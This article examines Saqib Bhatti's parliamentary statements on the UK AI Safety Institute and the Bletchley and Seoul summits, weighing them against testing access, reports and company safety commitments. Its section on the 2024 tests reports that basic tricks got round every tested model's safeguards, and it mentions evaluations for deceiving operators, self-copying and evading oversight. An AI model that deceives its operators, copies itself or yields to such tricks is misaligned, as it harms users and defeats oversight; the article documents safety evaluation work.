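# Saqib Bhatti on the UK AI Safety Institute and the legacy of the Bletchley Park summit

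## Who was Saqib Bhatti in government, and what had the Bletchley summit already set up?

Saqib Bhatti is a British Conservative politician. From 13 November 2023 to 5 July 2024 he was a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the UK ministry responsible for AI policy. In that post he often answered MPs' questions about the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests the most advanced AI models and studies their risks. He also answered questions about the results of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking site.

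He had set up neither of them. The summit closed, and the institute launched, eleven days before he became a minister.

### Bhatti's job, and who else held the AI brief

Bhatti entered the House of Commons in December 2019 as MP for Meriden, in the West Midlands. Before politics he was a chartered accountant and president of the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce. The DSIT job was his first as a minister, as he noted in *Saqib becomes a Minister in the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2023), an announcement on his own website. To take it he gave up a post as parliamentary aide to the culture department, a seat on the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Conservative Party's vice-chairmanship for business. (The announcement carries the date 28 November, but both the government's biography, *Saqib Bhatti MP*, and the membership records of the UK Parliament put his appointment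 on 13 November.)

Bhatti faced his first departmental questions two days into the job, while his Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, was in the United States. At least ten of the questions he took that day touched on AI, according to *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), the official report of debates as reprinted on the website Parallel Parliament.

Bhatti was Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy, not the AI minister. His main subjects included online safety, digital regulation, digital skills and semiconductors. *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)*, the government's description of the post, lists AI ninth among its ten duties and defines that duty narrowly, as "supporting the delivery" of the government's AI programme in the Commons, "including the AI Safety Institute".

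Viscount Camrose, who sat in the House of Lords, was the minister with AI in his title. He had been Minister for AI and Intellectual Property since the government created the post in March 2023, as the trade mark attorneys' institute CITMA reported in *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023). A peer cannot answer questions in the Commons, so DSIT needed an MP to do it. On 14 November 2023, Camrose answered a question on AI regulation in the Lords, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records, and Bhatti answered his in the Commons the next day.

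Camrose's formal duties, which the privacy professionals' association IAPP reproduces in *The Viscount Camrose*, use the same phrase about "supporting the delivery" of the AI programme, with "in the Lords" at the end. On paper, both junior ministers supported a programme that belonged to the department's head, Donelan, who signed the foreword to the institute's founding document. Bhatti told a meeting in February 2024 that Camrose "oversees AI and IP". Bhatti is most fairly described as the Commons spokesman for an AI policy that other people led, though his own work on digital regulation and international technology strategy brought him into contact with it fairly often.

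The Labour government that took office in July 2024 instead gave an MP, Feryal Clark, direct charge of AI regulation and the institute, as Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government. By 2025 the institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute.

Bhatti was re-elected at that election, for the redrawn constituency of Meriden and Solihull East, and went into opposition. From 19 July to 6 November 2024 he was a shadow minister for health and for science and technology. He then moved to culture and, on 22 July 2025, to education, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Saqib Bhatti*. He still had the education post in September 2026, when ConservativeHome published the party's full front bench, which included Ben Spencer as Shadow Minister for AI. In government and opposition combined, Bhatti was responsible for technology for just under a year.

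### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

The summit brought together national governments, AI companies, academics and civil society groups to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. DSIT reported the results a week later in a written statement that Parliament published as *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published their safety policies before the summit, with the UK's encouragement. At Bhatti's first questions, the Scottish National Party MP Anum Qaisar asked why the Scottish Government "was blocked" from taking part, and Bhatti replied that the UK Government had represented the Scottish people.

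Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which set out a first shared understanding of frontier AI and its risks. The signatories promised to keep working together on the scientific evidence about those risks, and said that developers of frontier AI bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The declaration is a statement of intent, and DSIT's account of it includes no legal duty on companies.

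Participants in the discussions identified misuse, loss of human control and sudden leaps in capability as especially pressing. They also discussed harms already visible, such as disinformation and the widening of existing inequalities. DSIT recorded "a range of views" on which risks should come first.

The agreement on testing was separate from the Declaration, though the two are easily confused. Governments and companies reached it at a session on the second afternoon. DSIT described it twice in the same statement, and the descriptions don't quite match. In the summary at the top, DSIT called it a joint agreement that frontier models will undergo safety tests before and after release. Further down, DSIT wrote that countries had committed, "depending on their circumstances", to developing state-led evaluation, and that companies had agreed to "support" their next models undergoing "appropriate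 independent evaluation and testing".

The second version is much weaker. It leaves open which tests are appropriate, who runs them, how much access the testers get and what happens if a model does badly. Still, the principle that states have a part in testing the most advanced models was new enough to matter. Companies accepted it, and those present agreed to work with the UK's institute on pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it.

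At the summit, the UK also commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair a group of academics writing a "State of the Science" report on what advanced AI can do and what dangers it poses. The countries at the summit would supply an advisory panel, and the new institute would house Bengio's secretariat. The report would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit.

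All this cost DSIT £27.7 million in the 2023/24 financial year. Officials gave the figure in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. For scale, the government later set aside £10 million to help the country's regulators prepare for AI. (The two sums bought very different things, and the summit figure covers only DSIT's own spending.)

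### How a taskforce became the AI Safety Institute

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months learning to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The taskforce's demonstrations informed the discussions at Bletchley. On 2 November the government announced in a press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that the taskforce would become a permanent body under the new name. Ian Hogarth remained chair, and the taskforce's external advisory board stayed on. The institute's first task was to have testing systems in place before the release of the powerful models, including open-source ones, that ministers expected in 2024. It would have priority access to a new national supercomputing network, and it had partnerships from the start with Singapore and with a US institute of the same name.

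*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding document for the institute, which Donelan presented to Parliament, says its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advances quickly and unexpectedly. Because the mission refers to surprise rather than harm, the institute can succeed by finding out what a model can do and telling the government in time. The document leaves it to others to act on that information.

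DSIT gave the institute three functions to begin with:

1. **Evaluating advanced AI systems.** The early tests would cover help for criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.
2. **Foundational safety research.** DSIT's reasoning was that tests alone cannot make AI safe, and that they may have basic limits as a way of assessing risk.
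3. **Exchanging information** between governments, companies, academics and the public, on a voluntary basis.

The case for having the state do this work was that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. Some tests also need secret national security knowledge that only governments hold.

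DSIT said the institute "is not a regulator". It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. DSIT also acknowledged that evaluators might fail to find the full extent of a model's abilities, or to establish that its safeguards work.

The press release was more confident. In it, the government promised the British people "peace of mind" and said it would make sure that developers were not "marking their own homework". Both texts are official and date from November 2023, so a minister describing the institute could draw on either. The cautious text is the better guide to what the institute could do, because it sets out the powers the institute lacked.

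### What the evidence for Bhatti's views is worth

By convention, a minister defends the government's agreed position in public, whatever he thinks of it in private, so "Bhatti said" mostly means that Bhatti was stating the government's position. How much a reader can learn about Bhatti himself depends on the kind of record.

Bhatti's oral answers in the Commons are the most reliable record of what he said, since the official report is close to word for word. MPs submit the opening question in advance, so the minister arrives with a prepared reply. The follow-up comes without notice, though officials try to guess it, and the answer to it is most likely to contain the minister's own phrasing and mistakes. On 13 December 2023, for instance, Bhatti said that "more than 28 countries" plus the EU had signed the Declaration, when the number of countries was 28.

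These answers are also short and often don't address the question. When the Labour MP Preet Kaur Gill asked on 15 November whether he saw an urgent need for binding rules on frontier AI, he talked about faked recordings of politicians and didn't mention binding rules. That answer doesn't show whether he supported or opposed them.

Officials normally draft a minister's answers to MPs' written questions, and the department issues them in the minister's name. Bhatti's written answers are therefore good evidence of what DSIT wanted on the record on a given day, but they reveal little about what he believed. Much the same is true of the prepared text of his longest contribution on AI, a statement to the Commons on 23 May 2024. It gives the government's case at more length than any of the answers, but it is also a departmental text. Only the exchanges with MPs that follow such a statement are unscripted.

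Bhatti also spoke and took questions at a meeting of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, an informal group of MPs and peers, in a Commons committee room on 26 February 2024. The group had invited views on the government's latest plans for regulating AI. He spoke more fully there than in the chamber, but the only record is APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024), which the group's secretariat describes as a "creative transcript" that leaves some points out.

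The transcript has obvious errors. In it, Bhatti recalls his second week "in the role as Secretary of State", a post he never held. Another line reads "On my first day the Secretary of State I was already in America". He presumably said that Donelan was already in America, which fits what he told the Commons at the time. A more substantive error is the description of the institute as testing "AI regulatory frameworks or models", when its job was to test models. Bhatti's opening remarks sound like natural speech, but his replies to questions are so smooth in places that somebody has probably rewritten them.

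Bhatti came closest to speaking for himself at the meeting. He described "a personal mission" to get the opportunities of AI talked about as much as the risks, and introduced his case against early legislation as "my fundamental belief". But when Marcus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, later asked what a future regime for frontier models might look like, Bhatti pointed out that his officials were in the room and said he would not share his personal opinion.

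Those two remarks are the most likely to be his own, since he marked them as personal and no convention required him to. The exact words may still be the secretariat's. Where the official report also records him making a point, such as that the government had not ruled out legislation, at least the position is secure, but the transcript is the only source for the "fundamental belief".

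## What did Bhatti say the AI Safety Institute was for, and did his account of its testing hold up?

At Bhatti's first departmental questions on 15 November 2023, Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, said AI was already helping hospitals. He wanted to know why the government had not asked its new institute to look for other ways of improving public services.

Bhatti replied to Kyle that the institute "will look at the risks involved", as Parallel Parliament records. He then talked about working with the private sector, the benefits of AI and a regulatory framework that would encourage growth. He did not explain why public services fell outside the institute's remit.

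Bhatti could point to a simple explanation. When the government turned its taskforce into the institute, DSIT kept the job of finding public-sector uses for AI, as Buckley explained in *The AI Safety Institute's Ambitions and Progress Reports* (2024), written for the trade association techUK. By the following May, a separate government team, i.AI, was leading or supporting pilots across the public sector.

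Kyle became Secretary of State in July 2024 and could have widened the institute's remit. A year later, his junior minister Feryal Clark still described it, much as Bhatti had, as a body for giving governments a scientific understanding of AI risks (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

Bhatti's written answers about the institute stay close to departmental wording. One on his website, headed "AI Safety Institute", opens by calling the institute the first state-backed organisation focused on "advancing AI safety for the public interest". The founding document has almost the same sentence, but with "advanced AI safety", meaning the safety of the most advanced systems. The change is probably a slip, but it makes the remit sound broader than it was.

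On 9 May 2024 Bhatti answered a question about whether the institute would test the effects of AI on elections. He said it would study how advanced systems affect individuals and society, and that part of this work would "explore the impacts of frontier AI on democracy", according to Parallel Parliament. The first partner would be the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. He gave no date for any results. The tests that the institute published eleven days later did not cover elections, although by November its areas of testing included effects on society.

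### Staff, money and the San Francisco office

Bhatti said in a written answer of 19 February 2024, recorded by Parallel Parliament, that ten officials worked in the central team that owned the government's register of AI risks. They were part of a group of "roughly 200" that included both DSIT's AI Policy Directorate and the institute. At least 15 other departments had their own people working on AI risks, but DSIT held no numbers for them.

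The 200 includes officials who worked on regulation, strategy and international relations, so it is not the institute's headcount, and Bhatti gave no separate number for the institute. The technical staff of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a better measure of its capacity to test models. It had passed 30 researchers by May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in the same report that DSIT had employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023.

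Bhatti did not give the institute's budget in any known answer. In 2023 the government announced £100 million for the institute's predecessor, the taskforce, as Tech Monitor reported that June. It then promised to fund the institute each year for the rest of the decade at the taskforce's 2024–25 level. Because the £100 million was allocated to the taskforce, it doesn't show what the institute spent in its first year. AISI's current description of its work includes more than £15 million in research grants, which are only part of its running costs.

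Bhatti mentioned the planned San Francisco office in his Commons statement on 23 May 2024, three days after Donelan announced it. He said it would add to the institute's technical skills and strengthen its standing as "a global authority on AI safety". Government Technology reported in *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* that the office was due to open that summer with a small technical team under a research director. Donelan had also given a more practical reason for the office, which was to be close to the large AI companies based there. The institute depended on those companies' goodwill for access to their models.

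### How the institute tested models in 2024

The institute could test a model before deployment only if the company agreed to give access, since it had no power to demand it. It chose models by considering how widely available they would be and how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, which it estimated from factors such as the computing power used in training. If the tests found a problem, the company decided how to respond. Viscount Camrose said in a written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the institute would publish its findings "where it is appropriate", subject to commercial confidentiality and national security.

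The public therefore saw little of the pre-deployment work. The best view of the institute's methods comes from its April 2024 tests of five large language models already on the market. The institute published the results on 20 May, the day before the Seoul summit opened, and identified the models only by colour (AISI, 2024).

The testers measured hacking ability with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The strongest models solved more than half of the 83 puzzles meant for high-school students but made little progress on the 12 meant for university students. Because a model might have seen published puzzles and their solutions during training, the institute also wrote ten new ones. The models did about as well on those, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

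The institute asked the models more than 600 unpublished questions about chemistry and biology and compared their answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and take up to an hour over each question. Most models did about as well as the experts, though one gave incomplete answers more often. That difference is less certain, because another AI model graded the answers and its grades often differed from those of human graders on which answers were partly correct. The broader finding is more reliable, because the AI grader almost never passed an answer that the humans had marked wrong.

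The institute also tested whether models could carry out computer tasks without supervision. Testers connected them to software tools for running code and editing files. Two models completed between 20 and 40 per cent of the tasks that would take a human engineer less than an hour. No model finished any of the longer tasks, which would take a person four to 20 hours. The models often planned well at the start, then failed to check their work or correct early mistakes.

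The results on safeguards were the most worrying. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. The institute tried to get round that training in four of the models, using fairly basic tricks through the interface ordinary software developers use. Given five attempts, every model complied at least once with almost every harmful question. The tricks also barely reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so a user who got past the safeguards could probably expect a competent answer.

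These results cover 2024 models in test conditions, and the institute warned that people might use the models in ways it had not anticipated. It gave each developer the detailed findings on that developer's model. In keeping with its founding document, it did not declare any model safe or unsafe.

The institute ran the exercise on Inspect, its own software for building and running such tests, which it had released for free ten days earlier. Researchers elsewhere can use Inspect to repeat a test in the same way and compare the results. Bhatti's website lists the opening lines of three written answers about Inspect from that month. These lines match answers on Parallel Parliament, but the copies there don't name the minister, so the attribution to Bhatti relies on his website.

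One question was how the government would monitor Inspect's effect on global safety standards. According to the answer on Parallel Parliament, the institute would track Inspect's uptake through usage data from GitHub, the site where programmers download it. Those data can show that people are using a tool, but not whether anyone has adopted a common standard because of it. Better evidence came in November 2024, when the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, reported that other governments and some leading developers were using Inspect, though they gave no numbers.

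A second questioner asked how DSIT would encourage the use of Inspect in healthcare and transport projects. According to Parallel Parliament, the reply was that Inspect would not directly support the development of new products. This was the same division of labour Kyle had asked about in November, with the institute studying risks and others finding uses for AI.

### Had the companies handed over their unreleased models?

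In his statement of 23 May 2024, Bhatti told MPs that the institute had "conducted its first pre-deployment testing for potential harmful capabilities on advanced AI systems". The House of Commons' *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives the full exchange. At the time, people had good reason to ask how much testing there had been.

Ministers had set very high expectations for the testing. In June 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, said that the leading laboratories would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models. A week after Bletchley the government told the Commons that it had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" and called this "truly a game changer", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak at the summit, told MPs afterwards that nine leading developers had agreed to such testing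 for the most extreme risks.

On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether the institute had been given access to the new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made changes at its request. According to Parallel Parliament, Donelan said that the institute was testing models both before and after release, but that she could not say which because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". On changes, she said only that the government expected "relevant action" where it found risks.

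Two days later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, on its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given access to unreleased models. Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that a failure to get access, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to win public trust.

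The institute's own account was more encouraging but also lacked detail. In its May 2024 progress report, Hogarth wrote that "we ran our tests on a frontier model before it was deployed" and described "real engagement" from the leading companies. He did not name the model, publish the results or say how many companies had done more than talk.

Bhatti's claim is true in a limited sense. Politico's report was critical of the government and Hogarth was defending his own organisation, yet both reported that at least one developer gave access to at least one model before release. That supports the claim of a "first" test but not the plural in "advanced AI systems", since Hogarth wrote of a single model. A listener who remembered the promises made after Bletchley could easily have concluded that the scheme was working across the industry.

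In the same sentence, he also wrongly said that the institute had "published its first full results". It had published what it called a snapshot and a subset of its results, all for models that were already public. A written answer from the same week, listed on Bhatti's website and shown on Parallel Parliament, used the more accurate phrase "headline results". His sentence also put the pre-deployment testing and the published results side by side, though they were separate exercises.

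Chris Bryant, replying for Labour, asked Bhatti whether the companies at Bletchley had shared their models with the institute before deploying them, "as the Prime Minister pledged they would". He also asked whether companies were "still marking their own homework". Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, had used much the same phrase when he explained to the committee why the government wanted an institute.

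Bhatti did not answer the question about sharing models. He talked about stroke diagnosis, breast cancer scans, election security and investment in British technology, and he accepted that the agreements were voluntary. Bryant had asked more than a dozen questions in one speech, and ministers in that position choose which to answer. But this question was directly about what Bhatti had just claimed, and commercial secrecy doesn't fully explain his silence, because he could have said "some of them" or "not yet all of them" without naming a company or a model.

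The committee's report went to the printers on the day of that exchange. The MPs asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, say what had changed as a result, and name any developer that had refused access. Clark repeated the call to name such developers when the report came out, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* (2024). DSIT did not respond when a journalist asked whether it had tested all the models that companies had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

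The general election came before any formal reply, so the new Labour government replied instead. In January 2025 it said that work was continuing on agreements with developers for access both before and after release, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. More than a year after Bletchley, the government was still negotiating access that ministers had described as secured.

### Access and testing since Bhatti left office

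The institute's access to models did improve. Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that by November 2024 it had evaluated 16 models, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it to test their most advanced systems. Two of those companies were among the three that Politico had described in April as holding back. The institute was now naming its partners publicly, which suggests that the secrecy Donelan had insisted on applied more to particular models and results than to which companies cooperated. According to Hersey's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024), officials said that companies came forward because the institute was "world leading", and they hoped that promised legislation would make it easier to work with more companies.

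On 14 February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle, by then Secretary of State, presented the change as part of protecting national security and citizens from crime. His accompanying letter, DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*, describes close work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. He also wrote that the institute should prepare for future risks as well as present ones, and cited Yoshua Bengio's international report, which warned about AI systems that act without human direction.

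The institute kept testing under its new name and had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a written answer from the technology minister Kanishka Narayan on Parallel Parliament. Neither that total nor the earlier 16 separates models tested before release from those tested after, as the five in April 2024 were. The totals are good evidence that the institute was busy, but weaker evidence that companies kept the particular promise they made at Bletchley.

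Those five models now look very limited. The best of them had struggled with hacking puzzles for university students. In 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began completing tasks that normally need a decade of professional experience. They could also finish hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from under 5 per cent in late 2023. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that the institute could still get round the safeguards in every system it tested, although they had become harder to defeat.

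In 2026, the first task the institute lists when describing its work is testing leading systems before their public release. Its recent studies go well beyond the question-and-answer tests of 2024. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialist biological software from limited information. This matters because developers may try to control dangerous tools by restricting who can use them.

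The legal position is much as Bhatti left it, and companies can still release a model without showing it to the institute first. Narayan gave the figure of 30 models in answer to a question about making pre-deployment testing compulsory, and he described the existing arrangement as "voluntary collaboration". In April 2026 he was asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that the institute's role was to build up evidence for government decisions, and that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point where people use them.

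## What did he say Bletchley had achieved, and what became of it?

At his first questions, on 15 November 2023, Bhatti also used the summit as proof that Britain led the world on AI. The Conservative MP Tracey Crouch had asked why the King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans for the coming session, left out AI. Bhatti replied that Britain was "seen as a global leader in this field" and that other countries were looking to it "to lead the way". He offered the Declaration and a conversation with Donelan the day before as evidence, according to Parallel Parliament. When Labour's Matt Rodda pointed out that the US and the EU were both acting to regulate AI, Bhatti gave him much the same reply.

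The US and China were both among the 28 signatories, which showed that Britain could bring rivals together, but the signatures were not evidence that anyone was copying British policy.

A month later Bhatti described the summit's purpose even more broadly. Patrick Grady, of the Scottish National Party, cited research by the Institute for the Future of Work that found audits of AI recruitment tools often fail to ensure compliance with equality law, and asked what the government was doing about it. Bhatti replied, "That is exactly why we had the AI safety summit."

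The summit's agenda partly supports him. In oral evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness who had worked on the summit told MPs that it included sessions on "risks from the integration into society", among them bias and discrimination. But the summit was about frontier models, and none of its agreements covered how employers should check software that sorts job applications. Bhatti gave a better answer later in the same exchange, when he said the government would work on guidance with the equality, data protection and employment agency regulators.

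On 21 February 2024 the Conservative MP Luke Evans asked about progress in bringing more countries on board. Bhatti mentioned "ongoing work" and his own conversations with G7 partners, but named no new country. Five days later, at the parliamentary group's meeting, he called Bletchley a "line in the sand", according to APPG AI's edited transcript. The phrase usually means a limit not to be crossed, but the Declaration set no such limit, so the phrase fits better if he meant a starting point.

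He was less forthcoming about who had been at Bletchley. In November 2023 an MP asked for both the invitation list and the attendance list. Bhatti's written answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), linked to a list of organisations "which attended" but did not address the invitations. In January 2024 he was asked for the names of individuals. His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), described what seems to be the same list as showing organisations that had confirmed "prior to" the summit, so it recorded who planned to come. He said a fuller list would follow "in due course", once officials had dealt with data protection rules.

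His reply about the Scottish Government's exclusion was no fuller. He said only that the UK Government had represented Scotland. He may have had in mind that international relations are a matter for the UK Government under the devolution settlement, but he didn't say so.

### The statement of 23 May 2024

Bhatti gave his fullest account of the Bletchley legacy when he reported the results of the AI Seoul Summit to the Commons the day after it ended. Britain and South Korea had co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May, and Donelan had led for Britain.

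Governments signed three texts at the Seoul summit, all reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a short declaration and an annex on scientific cooperation. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. Separately, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

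Bhatti told MPs that "the same countries came together again". That was roughly true of the ministers but not of the leaders, who were a much smaller group. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but were not on the ministers' list of signatories in Seoul, which included Mexico and New Zealand for the first time.

### Bengio's scientific report

The interim version of the report Britain commissioned from Yoshua Bengio came out the week before Bhatti spoke. Bhatti called it "fully independent" and said that Britain provided its secretariat, inside the AI Safety Institute. Both can be true, because independence depends on who controls the text. Each participating country nominates someone to an advisory panel, but the expert writers decide what goes in.

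The arrangement requires very little else of governments. In the Seoul annex, leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies "where appropriate", but no country promised to act on a finding.

Bhatti praised the speed of the work by comparing it with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which appear every five to seven years. The comparison is slightly generous to Bengio's team, since their report was an interim one and climate reports take so long partly because governments approve the summaries line by line. Bhatti described the contents more fairly, telling MPs that every existing method for assessing the risk of advanced models had limitations. This was awkward for the government, which had just set up an institute to assess those models.

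This arrangement has lasted better than the others he described. A full edition followed in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026 under a DSIT publication number. More than 100 experts contributed and, according to Bengio and colleagues, "collectively had full discretion" over the content. They found that ways of managing the risks were improving but still insufficient.

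Twenty-nine countries nominated panel members for the second edition, including China, according to the list in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. The United States nominated no one and declined to back the report.

### The partnerships and the "Bletchley effect"

Bhatti called an agreement with the United States a "landmark" that would let the two countries' institutes "work together seamlessly". Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had signed it on 1 April 2024. It was a memorandum of understanding, which records intentions and is not normally legally binding.

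Donelan listed the memorandum's contents in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The two sides intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, collaborate on research, "explore" exchanges of staff and share information. The only target an outsider could check was "at least one joint testing exercise", on a model already open to the public. "Seamlessly" was optimistic, because information sharing was subject to national laws and to contracts, and a company's contract could stop one institute from telling the other what it had found in an unreleased model. But the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published the results that November, which went beyond the memorandum's target.

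Bhatti also mentioned "high-level partnerships" with France, Singapore and Canada, but did not say what they involved. The partnership with Canada was only days old, and techUK (2024) listed it among the institute's news for the Seoul summit. Britain kept up at least two of the three partnerships. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) cites a new agreement with Singapore in November 2024 and a joint statement by the British and Canadian prime ministers in June 2025.

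He then made his largest claim for Britain's influence:

- Since the UK launched its institute, he said, other countries had "followed suit".
- The United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU had "all established" state-backed organisations dedicated to frontier AI safety.
- World leaders had now agreed to bring these bodies into a global network, "showcasing the Bletchley effect in action".

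The language was that of Donelan, who had used "Bletchley Effect" in the government's press releases from Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* quotes her as saying that other nations "followed this call to arms".

The United States does not fit this account. Sunak announced the British institute in a speech on 26 October 2023. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, announced the American one in London on 1 November, a day before the British launch, and the British government's launch press release named it as a partner. Sunak's earlier speech may have hurried the Americans along, but they did not set up their institute in response to the British launch. Its work grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October.

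"All established" was premature too. Canada had announced an institute but did not launch it until November 2024, the same month as South Korea. The EU's AI Office is also responsible for enforcing the EU's AI law, so it was never "dedicated" to frontier safety as the British institute was. Leaders used more careful wording in the Seoul Declaration, supporting efforts "to create or expand" institutes and including "supervisory bodies" among them.

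Bhatti also made the terms of the network sound firmer than they were in the agreed text. He said participants "will share information about models" and "will also monitor and share information" about harms and safety incidents. In the annex, published separately as the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to develop a network. They listed information sharing among steps that "may" follow, "as appropriate", so signing the text did not commit a country to share anything.

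The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Kenya and Australia among its members, and has since run joint tests of models. The British institute later replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In December 2025 the network also dropped "Safety", becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes its technical work quite accurately, but it also suggests how far governments had moved from the language of Bletchley.

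### What the 16 companies promised

Bhatti's prepared text described the Frontier AI Safety Commitments accurately. It closely followed the UK government's press release from two days earlier, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain how it would keep risks below them. It would take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It would not develop or deploy a model at all if nothing could bring the risks below the thresholds.

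The company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. It can also withhold details from the public if they are too commercially sensitive. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

Later in the debate, the Conservative MP Mark Logan asked about China, and Bhatti paraphrased the commitments without a script. According to the House of Commons record, he said the companies had given a written promise not to "deploy or develop models that test the thresholds". That is much stricter than what they had promised. A company might set its threshold at serious help with building a biological weapon, and then train a model that has the necessary knowledge. The commitments would still let it release that model if it concluded that its safeguards kept the risk low enough, while Bhatti's version would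 require it to stop.

He then said that the thresholds "will be divined at the AI action summit in France". ("Divined" is presumably a mishearing of "defined".) This was also wrong, because each company was to define and publish its own thresholds before the summit. He had probably confused these with the thresholds that governments were discussing. Neither mistake appears in his prepared text, but an MP who heard only his answer to Logan would have thought too highly of the deal.

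Like Bhatti, DSIT was reluctant to discuss how much the promises were worth. When asked whether voluntary promises were enough, given the reported gaps in access for testing, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Most of the companies did publish something. Four more firms joined after Seoul, and by late 2025 twelve of the 20 had published frameworks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also counted twelve. Two of those came from late joiners, Magic and Nvidia, so the record of the original 16 looks like this:

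| Original signatories | Position in METR's list |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Published a framework |
| IBM, Samsung | Published something narrower: a summary of existing practices (IBM) and a framework for AI that runs on devices (Samsung) |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Had not published a framework |

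Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, including the American companies with the most advanced models. That is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty attached. But the gaps weaken Bhatti's argument about global reach, since he had stressed that the signatories came from the US, the EU, China and the Middle East. Neither Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16, nor Mistral, the only one based in the EU, had published a framework. The two Chinese firms that joined later, 01.AI and Minimax, hadn't either.

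### Shared thresholds, and China's missing signature

Bhatti told MPs that countries had agreed "for the first time, to develop shared risk thresholds". He then made the stronger claim that they had "agreed to set thresholds" for when a model's abilities could pose severe risks. His examples were helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight.

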